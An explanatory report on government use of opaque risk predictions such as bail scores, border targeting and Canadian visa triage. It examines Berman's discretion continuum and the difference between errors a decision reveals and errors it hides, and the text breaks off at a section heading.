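# When Opaque Predictions May Guide Discretionary Government Decisions: Visible Errors, Hidden Errors, Bail and Entry

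## How a government decision comes to rest on an opaque prediction

Government agencies use statistical predictions about individuals to help decide whom to search, audit, detain or admit. Some of these predictions are opaque, meaning the person affected, the official and the court cannot find out what a score is based on, because the method is either secret or too complex to follow. The harm from a mistake varies greatly among these decisions.

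A customs officer at a US airport has time to open only a few of the arriving passengers' suitcases. In *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, the legal scholar Berman (2018) gives the choice of which suitcase to open as an example of a decision for which US law requires no individual suspicion. The officer's agency, Customs and Border Protection, runs a database called the Automated Targeting System, which compares data about travellers and cargo with police and intelligence records. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calls it a "decision support tool" in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017).

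At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a newly arrested defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Courts in parts of the United States give the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record to estimate how likely the person is to miss a hearing or be arrested again.

In Canada, an officer decides whether a foreigner may visit, but before the officer opens the application, software has sorted it and may have approved part of it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, began using the software for online applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to all other countries in January 2022, according to its 2025 briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

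### From past records to a score

To build the PSA, researchers for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US charity, collected 1.5 million past cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). (*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, a later check of the score in New Mexico, gives the number as about 750,000.) From these cases, the researchers chose the nine facts that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss court or commit a new crime.

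Machine learning automates more of that search. *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, by the administrative-law scholar Coglianese, defines it roughly as a computer looking for patterns in a large set of records when nobody has specified in advance which variables matter or what form the relationship takes. In the common version, which Berman describes, the programmer supplies a training set of past cases for which both the descriptive facts (the "features") and the outcome to be predicted (the "target") are known. An algorithm then produces a model, a formula that links features to target. The formula turns a new person's features into a score.

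People make choices throughout the building of a predictive model. An agency that wants to predict crime has records of arrests, so it predicts arrests instead, and groups whom the police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the data. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, list this choice of target among several decisions that programmers tend to treat as settled before the mathematics begins. Another is whose records to include. Bail models usually learn only from defendants whom judges released, since a person in jail has no chance to skip a hearing.

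A model that fits its training set well may still be useless, because it may have picked up accidents of those particular records. Programmers therefore hold back some cases as a test set and compare the model's predictions for them with the actual outcomes. Validation means checking predictions against outcomes not used to build the model, and it needs repeating when a tool moves to a new place. For example, the research firm PRA (2025) tested the PSA scores on 4,570 cases from Pennington County, South Dakota.

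Validation does not identify a single correct model. Berman imagines two models built from the same crime data, each of which classifies 98 per cent of defendants correctly. One misclassifies persons A, B and C, while the other misclassifies X, Y and Z instead. Overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, but the choice between them determines which defendants are misclassified.

How much of this an outsider can follow depends on the kind of model. The PSA is relatively easy to follow. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, which helps courts use the score, sets out the arithmetic. Each factor carries a published number of points. The points for missed hearings and for new arrests convert to two scales from 1 to 6, and the points for violent arrest determine whether a defendant gets a "violence flag". A neural network passes the features through layers of intermediate calculation in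 which no single number corresponds to anything an official would recognise as a reason.

Some flags depend little on machine learning, though the result is much the same for a traveller. The targeting system at the US border relies at least in part on rules that analysts write. According to Just Security, a US law and policy forum, the agencies base these rules on enforcement data, classified intelligence and "patterns of suspicious activity", and the system then searches airline, border-crossing and vehicle records for people who match.

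### Thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

An officer must decide whether to open a suitcase, so a score has to be converted into a yes-or-no answer. A threshold does this by flagging everyone who scores above a chosen level. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (2015) models a port where containers pass through a series of stations, each of which tests one attribute against a preset level and returns pass or fail. Moving any of those levels changes both the chance of stopping a harmless container and the chance of letting a dangerous one through.

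In an invented example, 10,000 passengers land in a day and 100 of them carry forbidden goods. The base rate, the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome, is 1 per cent. At a low threshold, the model flags 90 of the 100 carriers and 10 per cent of everyone else. The 990 innocent passengers it flags are false positives, and the 10 carriers it misses are false negatives. The table shows how these results change with the threshold or the base rate.

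| Setting | Carriers flagged | False negatives | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 100 carriers | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| High threshold, 100 carriers | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |
| Low threshold, 2,000 carriers | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% |

With 100 carriers and the low threshold, the model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 passengers correctly, but eleven out of twelve people it flags have done nothing wrong. A rule that flagged nobody would be correct for 9,900 passengers and catch no carriers, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. In the bottom row, the same model at the same threshold distinguishes carriers from others equally well, but most of its flags are correct. An official who hears only that a tool is "90 per cent accurate" can't tell whether most of its flags are right or wrong.

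For a given model, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Only a better model or better records can reduce both. Berman argues that where to set the threshold is a policy decision. False positives in security work mostly burden individuals and false negatives mostly burden the public, so a cautious security agency and a civil-liberties lawyer will want different settings. Berman objects that officials or software vendors often make this choice without public debate, and that the finished score doesn't show that anyone made a choice. The choice is visible in bail decisions, because APPR requires each local court system to write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The same score can therefore lead to different treatment in two counties.

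To fill in a table like this for a real airport, inspectors would have to open some suitcases that the model rates as safe, because otherwise they couldn't count the false negatives. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) compares profiling with random and manual selection of arriving passengers. For a similar reason, it recommends screening some passengers in the lower-risk group, to see whether their risk has changed and to keep the model up to date.

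### How the flag reaches the official

Agencies use scores in different ways, and Canada's immigration department (IRCC) alone covers most of the range. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists the tools. Triage tools only assign files to officers. For routine visitor visa applications from abroad, a model approves the applicant's eligibility, then an officer checks admissibility (for instance, whether a criminal record bars entry) and makes the final decision. For the electronic travel authorisation, a light check on visitors who don't need a visa, the system gives final approval in some cases, using rules that officers wrote.

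All of the automatic decisions in that list are approvals. IRCC's briefing note adds that none of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal. But applications that don't qualify for automatic approval go to an officer, who may learn something from the sorting. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, on the immigration lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration, describes an earlier pilot with applications from China in which the software approved the lowest-risk tier and sent the medium and high tiers to officers.

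Bail scores are advisory. APPR states that the PSA does not replace the judge's discretion and that judges weigh it along with other information.

### Discretion in law and in practice

Discretion here means an official's legal freedom to choose among outcomes without meeting a fixed standard. The customs officer with the suitcases has a lot of it. A police officer who wants to make an arrest has much less, because US law requires probable cause.

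Lawyers have long noticed that officials' legal freedom to decide can differ from their actual freedom. *Limitations on Prosecutor's Discretionary Power to Initiate Criminal Suits* (Silkenat, 1971) compares two definitions of discretion. The jurist Roscoe Pound defined it as "an authority conferred by law" to act on one's own judgment and conscience. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, thought an official had discretion wherever the effective limits on official power left room to choose. Silkenat preferred Davis's definition for American prosecutors, because most statutes appeared to require them to bring charges when the evidence was clear, but in practice they declined as they saw fit and courts almost never intervened.

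A hurried official may have a free choice in law but too little time to use it. Canadian visa officers are a plausible example. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Ziaie Moayyed argues that once a file carries a high-risk flag, officers fall into automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and look for reasons to refuse. IRCC replied that its tools are mainly rule-based, work under human oversight and neither make nor alter decisions. The lawyer's argument rests on experience with refused clients, and nobody has published a test of how flags change Canadian officers' decisions. Still, two minutes gives an officer little time to form a view that differs from the flag. This report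 uses "discretion" to mean only the legal freedom to choose, and treats the time and inclination to use that freedom separately.

Discretion in the legal sense survives the two-minute file. The time and inclination to use it may not.

### Three sources of opacity

In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2020) gives three reasons a method can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, its readers may lack the expertise to follow it, or it may rely on a model so complex that no expert can explain its workings in terms of human reasons. Disclosure can end secrecy, but it helps readers who lack expertise only if someone also supplies an expert, and it does little when the model is too complex to explain.

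The best-known case of secrecy comes from sentencing. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates from one to ten how likely a person is to commit further crimes, and cited the result to justify a six-year prison term. Loomis could see the score but not the formula, which the company treats as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Chesterman thinks the law can already deal with this kind of secrecy, since a court can order the owner to produce the information.

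It is harder to persuade a government to disclose information when the secret is its own. The privacy organisation EPIC explains in *FOIA Cases* that travellers do not learn their risk assessment from the Automated Targeting System because DHS has exempted the system from the duty to notify them. Berman doubts that any government would reveal the features behind a border-security model, and one common reason for secrecy is that smugglers could use a list of them to avoid being flagged. Secrecy is a choice, though, since APPR (2022) requires every pretrial report to include the defendant's nine PSA factors and three scores.

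Publication helps less when readers cannot use what the agency publishes. Most defendants cannot understand source code, and Berman warns that even experts miss things in it. IRCC has published an impact assessment of its visa triage and an outside peer review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared those documents with Reddit discussions among applicants and found people still working out the likely criteria from one another's results. Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, so the study can't establish how common the confusion is, but it shows that an agency can publish a lot about a system without telling applicants how it sorts them.

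Fully disclosing a model that is too complex to understand yields a very large set of numbers and no reasons. Berman argues that the most powerful models tend to be the least intelligible, so limiting agencies to intelligible ones would sacrifice much of what makes machine learning useful. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that people can see when a simple points system gives a nonsensical answer, and correct it. Chesterman sees three remaining options: develop new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or refuse to let machines make those decisions.

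Coglianese would object that human decisions, especially those of large organisations, can be just as inscrutable. Berman partly agrees, since juries give no reasons, but replies that the legal system developed around human decision-makers, so lawyers can question an official and rules control what evidence a jury may see.

Even when a score is easy to understand, a person may not know how it affected the decision. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* counts this as opacity too. Loomis's judge cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history as well as the score, so nobody can say what the score added. The lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain in Canada have no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. Adding such a note to the file would be an easy fix.

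### When may an opaque prediction guide the decision?

Suppose an agency has a prediction it cannot or will not explain, and a decision that the law leaves largely to its officials. For Berman, the wider the officials' discretion, the less objectionable it is to use the prediction. Another proposal is to judge the use by what happens after a mistake. An officer who opens a flagged suitcase and finds only clothes learns at once that the flag was wrong, and the passenger has lost ten minutes. If a judge jails a defendant who would have come to court, or an officer refuses a visitor who would have gone home on time, nothing later reveals the error, and the loss may be permanent. May governments use opaque predictions only in cases like the suitcase search, or can testing, review or better explanation also justify using them in cases like bail and entry?

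## Whether wide discretion makes machine predictions more acceptable

Berman, writing about US law enforcement and national security, proposed that whether machine predictions are acceptable should depend on the official's legal freedom. Berman first supposes that a model is right in 99 per cent of cases, then asks whether officials could rely on it and still run what John Adams called "a government of laws". This assumption removes complaints about bad data and careless testing, which a better model would resolve, and leaves objections to opaque prediction as a way of governing.

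### Berman's argument

The argument rests on the rule of law, the idea that officials should use power under rules fixed in advance. Berman draws on legal philosophers to identify three values it protects. First, people can plan their lives because they know beforehand what conduct will lead the state to act against them. Second, officials cannot use force arbitrarily because they must justify it by known rules, if necessary before a neutral judge. Third, the government is legitimate, meaning that people have reason to respect and accept what it does. All three come in degrees, and some settings require more of them than others.

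Machine learning, on this account, has three traits that work against these values: opacity, arbitrary errors and hidden human choices. Opacity interferes most obviously with planning. A driver can avoid trouble with a radar gun by keeping to the speed limit, but a traveller can't avoid a risk flag in the same way, because the model may count entirely innocent behaviour and the agency won't say which. Opacity also weakens the limits on officials, because people have nothing to argue against if the government's only justification is that the algorithm flagged them.

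Governments already use tools that most people don't understand, such as DNA tests and breathalysers. Berman thinks these differ from machine predictions because national standards govern how officials use them. The closest parallel is the drug-sniffing dog. A dog can't explain its reactions, but it has to pass accredited training and it reacts to one kind of wrongdoing, so most people can avoid a search by not carrying drugs.

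Errors are arbitrary in that they depend on which of two equally accurate models an agency happened to choose. Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large population. Berman calculates that a model for spotting future terrorists, correct 99 per cent of the time, would flag about three million people in a US population of 300 million. Predictions are also arbitrary because a model uses only the data it receives. A defendant may have every hallmark of a flight risk and yet have decided, after this arrest, to change. A judge can take that decision into account. Human officials make many mistakes too, but Berman argues that their mistakes at least come from somebody's reasons.

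Some of the hidden choices sound purely technical. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the score used in the Loomis case, wrongly labelled black defendants as future offenders about twice as often as white defendants. Its designers had aimed for equal accuracy across races, which is a reasonable meaning of equality. Four teams of researchers then showed that a model with equal accuracy must have unequal false-positive rates if the groups' base rates differ. Somebody had to decide which kind of equality mattered, and for COMPAS it was a private company's programmers. The finished score doesn't show that decision, just as it doesn't show the choice of threshold.

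The next premise is that the rule of law matters more when a government action has worse consequences, so it matters more for imprisonment than for a suitcase search. Berman claims that existing law reflects this by giving officials less discretion when a false positive would do more harm. The amount of discretion can therefore indicate how harmful a mistake would be. Berman calls the resulting ranking of decisions "the discretion continuum". The table sets out its main examples, from most to least discretion.

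| Decision | What US law asks of the official | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|
| Where to send police patrols | No justification | More police on a quiet street |
| Whom to watch in public places | No justification | Unwanted scrutiny |
| Which suitcase to open at the border | No suspicion of the individual | Delay and some loss of privacy |
| Whom to stop and frisk | Reasonable suspicion, a moderate chance of crime | A short detention and a pat-down |
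| Whose home to search | Probable cause, a fair probability of finding evidence | Police going through a home |
| Whom to jail before trial | Clear and convincing evidence of a threat | Loss of liberty, perhaps for months |

In the top rows, officials may use almost any criterion, or none, but the Constitution still forbids them to choose people because of their race or religion.

From this ranking, Berman concludes that predictions belong at the top of the table, because the traits of machine learning, though the same everywhere, do less damage there. Nobody is entitled to know in advance where the police will patrol, so a secret patrol model doesn't disrupt anyone's lawful plans. At the bottom of the table, the legal standards exist to protect the three values, and an opaque score can't satisfy them. In *Ybarra v. Illinois*, for example, police with a warrant to search a tavern for drugs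 also frisked everybody inside. The Supreme Court held that they needed suspicion directed at each person they frisked. A model that flags people because they resemble past offenders has a similar weakness, since the resemblance may not be evidence of what this person did.

The table makes this conclusion look more obvious than it is. If machine learning conflicts with the rule of law, one might expect it to be most dangerous where officials have the most discretion. Berman acknowledges this objection and answers that officials have that discretion because these decisions pose so little threat to people.

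### The two benefits Berman expects

Even if a model does little harm, it must also do some good to be worth adopting. The first benefit Berman expects is less bias. An officer who needs no reason to choose one person over another can choose out of prejudice, and nobody will find out. Courts have long worried about this, so when they allow searches without individual suspicion, they often require a fixed rule for choosing targets, such as stopping every tenth car at a drink-driving checkpoint. The court that approved searches of New York subway passengers relied partly on the fact that officers on the spot did not choose whom to search. A model could restrict officers in the same way and, unlike the tenth-car rule, direct them towards likely offenders.

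The tenth-car rule reassures drivers because anybody can understand it and count the cars, but an opaque model can reassure only people who can test it, which weakens the comparison. The model may also move discretion to someone else instead of restricting it. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy*, describe how officials at every level of government buy machine-learning systems that replace the judgment of policymakers and front-line staff with an opaque logic. A border officer who follows a purchased model has less room for prejudice, but the vendor's choices affect every traveller.

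Berman assumes that the data and the model are free of improper bias, which is a strong assumption for police records. *The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024) describes a feedback loop that can result when they aren't. A model sends police to a neighbourhood, the police record more crime there because they are present, and the model uses the new records to send them back. This can happen with patrols, the decision at the top of the continuum. But Engstrom also points out that without data, police fall back on hunches about where to go, which may be better or much worse. An agency can examine and repair one central model more easily than the private habits of a thousand officers. On bias, then, the case for a model depends on whether somebody checks it and has the power to change it.

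The second benefit is better use of limited staff and money. Berman expects any model that an agency adopts to find crimes and threats more accurately than people do. The article's evidence for this is mixed. In a trial with the Los Angeles police, a model predicted about twice as much crime as human analysts did, but officers in Lincoln, Nebraska, found that they already knew most of what the software showed.

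A long tradition in psychology supports the expectation that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts, as Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) accepts much of that record but argues that researchers can compare a person with a formula only after turning the problem into machine-readable data with recorded outcomes, a form that suits the formula. It adds that populations often change faster than anyone updates the rules. These cautions matter less for suitcases, where every search produces a new outcome, than for decisions that produce few outcomes or none.

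Even a more accurate model may not be the best use of the money. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare better prediction with larger administrative capacity, using mathematical models and a case study of long-term unemployment in Germany. The same comparison applies to a port, where the money for a model could pay for more inspectors, but Berman compares the model only with officers' hunches.

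### Where discretion and stakes come apart

The continuum works well for its core examples because most of them come from the law on searches and seizures, where US courts have deliberately demanded more evidence for greater intrusions. Visas are an obvious place to check whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

An officer who handles a visitor's application has to judge what a stranger will do months from now. Under Canadian law, the officer must be satisfied that the visitor will leave on time, a standard about the officer's own state of mind. American courts generally refuse to review visa refusals, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), after an officer refused a visa to an American citizen's husband. A refusal can keep a family apart or end a plan to study, and Berman mentions barring entry as an example of a decision with much graver consequences than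 a dog's false alert. So a visa officer has some of the widest discretion in government and can impose some of its heaviest losses. Courts stay out of these decisions because they regard the admission of foreigners as a matter for Congress and the president, a reason unrelated to how much a refusal harms the applicant.

Engstrom gives a similar explanation for the freedom of enforcement agencies. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Opponents of the death penalty wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against prison officials who used drugs for lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal, even though lives were at stake. Engstrom attributes the rule to the limits of courts. Judges know less than an agency about how to spend its budget, nobody can reliably reconstruct why it pursued one target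 and not another, and lawsuits work best against a specific act that harms an identifiable person. Later decisions extended much of this protection to choices about whom to investigate. A company or person under investigation must usually go through a costly proceeding before challenging the result.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, offers an explanation of discretion that is worse for the continuum. Caputo argues that new technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them harder for courts and Congress to understand. The law has responded by checking agencies' procedures instead of the substance of their decisions. Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent rulings against agencies as an attempt to shrink government to a size that generalists can understand. If this is right, some officials have wide discretion because outsiders cannot follow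 what they do, and an opaque model would worsen the problem that produced their discretion.

A step that looks harmless can also lead to a serious loss. In 2020 Robert Williams spent thirty hours in a Detroit jail after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. On the continuum, running a photograph through a database resembles watching somebody in public, while an arrest requires probable cause. That requirement applied only after the match, and it did not prevent the arrest. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. An investigation may bring a struggling family useful services, but it can also lead to the removal of a child. Engstrom presents the Williams arrest as one of the horror stories behind criticism of government AI, but considers the Allegheny model more ambiguous because unaided human judgment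 in child protection was deeply biased too.

In a footnote, Berman lists nominations to the No-Fly List, the US government's register of people whom airlines may not carry, as high-discretion decisions. The main text counts the right to board an airplane among the interests that strict rules protect, and a court has required the government to give listed people notice and reasons. But the nomination leads to the refusal at the gate. If a model may guide the nomination because officials have discretion, the later safeguards can correct the prediction only after it has kept the traveller off a plane.

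Bail shows the opposite mismatch, with strict law and loose practice. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), a federal appeals court considered the treatment of people arrested for minor offences in and around Houston. The trial judge had found that bail hearings often lasted seconds and that officials usually kept to a preset schedule of amounts. Defendants who couldn't pay stayed in jail, though nobody had proved that they were dangerous. This was one county, and the courts ordered changes, but the case shows that a demanding standard may do little when hearings are too short to apply it.

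Other constrained decisions vary more than their rules would suggest. Judges who hear disability claims for the US Social Security Administration all apply the same rules, yet Engstrom reports that some grant benefits in 10 per cent of cases and others in 90 per cent. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) calls a system "roulette" when the outcome depends on who hears the case. Haim argues that lawsuits and legislation have done little to fix this and that agencies' internal quality controls have sometimes done better.

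These facts bear on Berman's claim that models have little to add in constrained decisions because legal standards already channel officials' choices. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2017 simulation on bail records in which a model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. The figures are uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But if the true gains were even a quarter as large, the existing safeguards would be leaving many avoidable mistakes. Berman could accept the numbers, because the article allows that models may be more accurate and objects to them on other grounds. They would still show that keeping models out of constrained decisions does real harm, partly to defendants who stay in jail unnecessarily.

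Agencies can also use machine learning in low-discretion decisions without basing those decisions on a prediction. The Social Security Administration built the Insight System, software that analyses judges' draft decisions and catches errors. The judge's own reasons still have to support the result. A rule that excluded machine learning from every low-discretion decision would prevent this error checking without protecting anybody, though Berman objects mainly to predictions about individuals.

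### How much of the argument survives

Berman has a good reply to several of these cases. The continuum ranks a decision by all the legal constraints on it, not only by the freedom of the official who makes it. Prosecutors and military officers who select targets have considerable discretion, but in a footnote Berman classes their decisions as low-discretion because criminal procedure constrains the prosecutors and the international laws of war constrain the officers. Berman also accepts that the law may have put some decisions in the wrong place on the continuum, and that people who find existing rights too weak may move those decisions towards the constrained end. Berman does not claim to identify exactly where predictions become unacceptable.

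The reply is partly convincing for prosecution. A prosecutor who charges the wrong person because of a score must still prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. But the score would influence the choice of whom to charge, and a trial does not review that choice. The Supreme Court has described the decision to prosecute as "particularly ill-suited to judicial review". A defendant who wins an acquittal may already have lost a job and spent months under suspicion. The reply is less convincing for the military example. The laws of war forbid certain attacks, but the person an officer selects gets no hearing before the attack and may not survive to complain.

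Both examples have grave outcomes, which may be why they seem out of place beside suitcase searches and patrols. If so, the claim that discretion falls as stakes rise is no longer a finding about the law, because the stakes helped determine which decisions were classed as low-discretion. The concession about misplaced decisions has the same problem. Placing visa refusals nearer the constrained end requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on how much discretion the law currently allows, and an agency that had such a measure could use it directly.

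Researchers should be able to measure discretion and penalty severity separately. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a collection of US local ordinances, defines enforcement discretion by how many people a law exposes to enforcement and how freely its wording lets officials decide whether, when and against whom to act. Because this definition leaves out the severity of the penalty, a researcher could rate each law's penalty as well and count how often wide discretion goes with light penalties. Berman relies on chosen examples, which can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is.

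LOCUS defines discretion as high when enforcement depends more on an official's choice than on a citizen's own conduct. People living under such a law already find it hard to plan, and being able to plan is the first of Berman's three values. Berman takes wide discretion as a sign that predictability matters little in that area, but it may equally be a sign that the legislature wrote a vague law. For example, a vague loitering ordinance lets the police stop almost anyone, but that doesn't make an opaque model suitable for enforcing it.

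Since 2018, scholars have tended to debate these premises rather than the continuum itself. Engstrom and Haim describe legal "grey holes", areas such as enforcement priorities where there is hardly any review, and treat the use of algorithms there as an accountability problem. Berman thinks prediction fits best in some of these same areas. Bell (2021) is closer to Berman on the flaws of machine learning. Under administrative law, officials are expected to judge people individually by announced criteria and to let outsiders review their decisions. Bell expects the conflict between machine learning and these norms to hold back agencies' most ambitious plans, at least for now.

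*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also questions the contrast between human discretion and machine rules, by asking whether judges' decisions already follow rule-like patterns. If they do, part of what Berman fears from a model already exists in the courtroom. A judge can still depart from the pattern when a case is unusual or the data contain a mistake, which the paper counts as a reason to keep a person in charge.

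Two parts of the argument seem sound. Where a false positive does little harm and the official would otherwise choose on a hunch, a tested model that somebody checks for bias is probably an improvement. And where the law requires reasons about a particular person, an unexplained score doesn't supply them, though whether proven accuracy could replace them is a separate dispute. But an opaque prediction isn't acceptable just because the law leaves the official free to decide. Berman's introduction states a more careful test, in which the rule of law is a lesser concern when discretion is wide, false positives do little harm and the efficiency gains could be large. The article later calls the level of discretion the most relevant variable. The earlier test is better because it would not approve a model for visa refusals merely because courts rarely interfere with visa officers' decisions.

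### Why the cost of a mistake is not enough either

An agency could drop discretion from the test and ask only how much a false positive would hurt. That would deal with visas and No-Fly nominations, but it would ignore the difficulty of checking the model's accuracy. In the thought experiment, the reader knows from the 99 per cent assumption that the model is accurate, but an actual agency has to find out, which is much easier for some decisions than others.

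Customs officers can count the flagged suitcases that contain nothing forbidden, but a visa section cannot count its mistaken refusals in the same way. Bail has the same problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* explains that the law bases the decision on what a defendant would do if released, but the records show crimes only for defendants whom judges released. No agency could therefore confirm the 99 per cent figure for entry or bail just by recording what happened next.

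Berman notices this difference but gives it a minor role. The article describes a drug dog's mistake as less troubling than a mistaken refusal of bail or entry because it is "easily falsifiable" and does no lasting harm. It adds that a model used for bail or entry can learn from its false negatives but never from its false positives. These remarks amount to a second criterion, whether errors can be discovered, which can conflict with the criterion of discretion. A home search is tightly constrained, yet if officers find nothing, they know within hours that the flag was wrong, although the family has already suffered the intrusion. Visa refusals are loosely constrained, and mistaken ones may never come to light. Discretion alone would favour using a model for visas over using one for home searches. But an agency that cares about discovering its errors has more reason to worry about visas,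 because without a count of false positives it can't show that its model is any better than an officer's hunch.

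## Which errors a decision reveals and which it hides

Berman's contrast between "easily falsifiable" mistakes and "non-falsifiable decisions" is useful but too coarse. Nearly every decision reveals some of its mistakes and hides others, so the definitions have to apply to individual mistakes rather than to whole decisions.

A falsifiable error is a mistake that the decision or its aftermath reveals, such as flagging a suitcase that holds only clothes. A non-falsifiable error is a mistake in an individual case that cannot be discovered because the decision prevents the event that would have tested the prediction, such as jailing a defendant who would have come to court.

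Many mistakes fall between the two. If an officer waves through a suitcase of cocaine, nothing at the airport reveals the mistake, but opening the case would. No one can check whether a jailed defendant would have come to the hearing if released, because the release never happened. Here, "hidden error" means any mistake that goes unseen, whether because no one checked or because the event that would reveal it never happened.

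The phrase "in an individual case" is needed because statisticians may be able to estimate how many people in a jail would have come to court if released without being able to identify any of them. "Mistake" means only that the flag and the facts disagree, so an officer who follows a sensible flag and finds nothing may have done nothing wrong.

### Popper's sense of the word

The philosopher Karl Popper made "falsifiable" famous in the 1930s by arguing that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. For Popper, falsifiability was a property of statements and a matter of logic. "This defendant will miss the hearing if released" passes Popper's test easily, since a court could release the defendant and wait. Detention doesn't make the statement any less testable in principle. It takes away the occasion for the test. The sense used here is practical: does this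 decision let the test happen? (Strictly, events falsify the prediction, so "falsifiable error" is shorthand for an error that events can expose.)

Popper also recognised that no single event contradicts a statement of probability, and risk scores have this problem. If a tool gives a defendant a 30 per cent chance of missing court, the score could be right whether or not the defendant appears. Only the results for a group can count against it, for instance if 60 of 100 defendants with that score miss court. A single prediction can be a false positive only after somebody has set a threshold above which defendants are classed as likely to miss court.

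No single author seems to have distinguished the two kinds of error in exactly these words. Berman supplied the adjective, but the concern behind it is much older. The legal scholar von Hirsch complained in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (1972) that researchers judged prediction tables by how many future offenders these identified, and seldom counted the harmless people the tables wrongly flagged.

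### One set of flags, two uses

Suppose an agency runs a tool on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the trait it is meant to predict. The tool flags 200 people, and 60 of them have the trait. That makes 140 false positives and 40 false negatives. What the agency does next will determine which of these errors anybody can see, though it won't change how good the predictions are.

If the trait is carrying forbidden goods and the flag leads to a search, officers open 200 bags and learn that 60 flags were right and 140 were wrong. Another 40 carriers leave among the 800 people whom nobody searched.

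If the trait is that a person would miss court, and a flag leads to detention, the judge jails the 200 people flagged and releases the other 800. Over the following months, 40 of the released defendants miss a hearing, and the court can identify them from its files. Of the 200 people in jail, 140 would have come back to court and 60 would not, but nothing that happens in jail shows which are which.

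| Use of the flag | 140 false positives | 40 false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Seen the same day | Hidden unless officers also open unflagged bags |
| Pre-trial detention | Hidden | Seen when the person misses court |
| Visa refusal | Hidden | Seen if the country records who leaves on time |

A visa refusal behaves like detention, because an applicant who never arrives has no chance to leave on time.

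Anywhere from none to all of the 200 jailed people might have missed court if released, so the detention records put the share of the whole group who would miss court anywhere from 4 per cent (the 40 known cases) to 24 per cent (those 40 plus all 200). The search records leave an even wider gap, since the 800 unopened bags could include anywhere from no carriers to 800. Customs can easily narrow this gap by opening some unflagged bags at random. If officers open 80 of the 800, they should find about four carriers, which implies about 40 among all the unflagged bags. A court could do the equivalent by releasing some of the people whom the tool rates as most likely to abscond. Courts are understandably reluctant to do that, and the statistical substitutes depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

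Officials are also blamed for the visible errors. In Big Think's *Laurence Tribe on the Preventative State*, an interview about detaining people to prevent future harm, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe says that officials are blamed if they free somebody who then does terrible harm, but not if they hold a harmless person: "You hold them. They do no harm. You think you got it right."

This could distort the bail system in the example. Suppose the court responds to the 40 missed hearings by lowering the threshold and jailing 120 more people, of whom 20 would have missed court. Among the 680 defendants still free, only 20 now miss a hearing, so the visible failure rate falls from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the court has also jailed 100 more people who would have appeared. Searches could drift the other way, towards too few. An officer who wants a better hit rate can open only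 the 50 most suspicious bags. If 30 of them contain something, the hit rate doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, while 70 carriers get through instead of 40. Officials have other motives as well, so neither drift is inevitable, but both would improve the figures officials see and so give them an incentive.

Falsifiability therefore belongs to each type of error within a decision, not to the decision as a whole. A drug dog's false alerts are easy to discover, but nobody notices the drugs it misses. With bail, mistaken releases are easy to discover, while mistaken detentions go unnoticed. When an agency reports a low error rate, it matters a great deal which type of error it could count.

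The same prediction can also move from one row of the table to another when officials stop acting on it. In a study that von Hirsch cites, Gottfredson applied a table for predicting parole violations to 2,132 men in California. The worst-scoring third included 46 per cent of all violators, but 33 per cent of the men in that third did not violate parole. Gottfredson could count these false positives only because everybody in the sample was on parole. The figure is a poor guide to prisoners whom the parole board kept inside, since the board had presumably released the men it thought safer.

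### When the decision prevents the outcome

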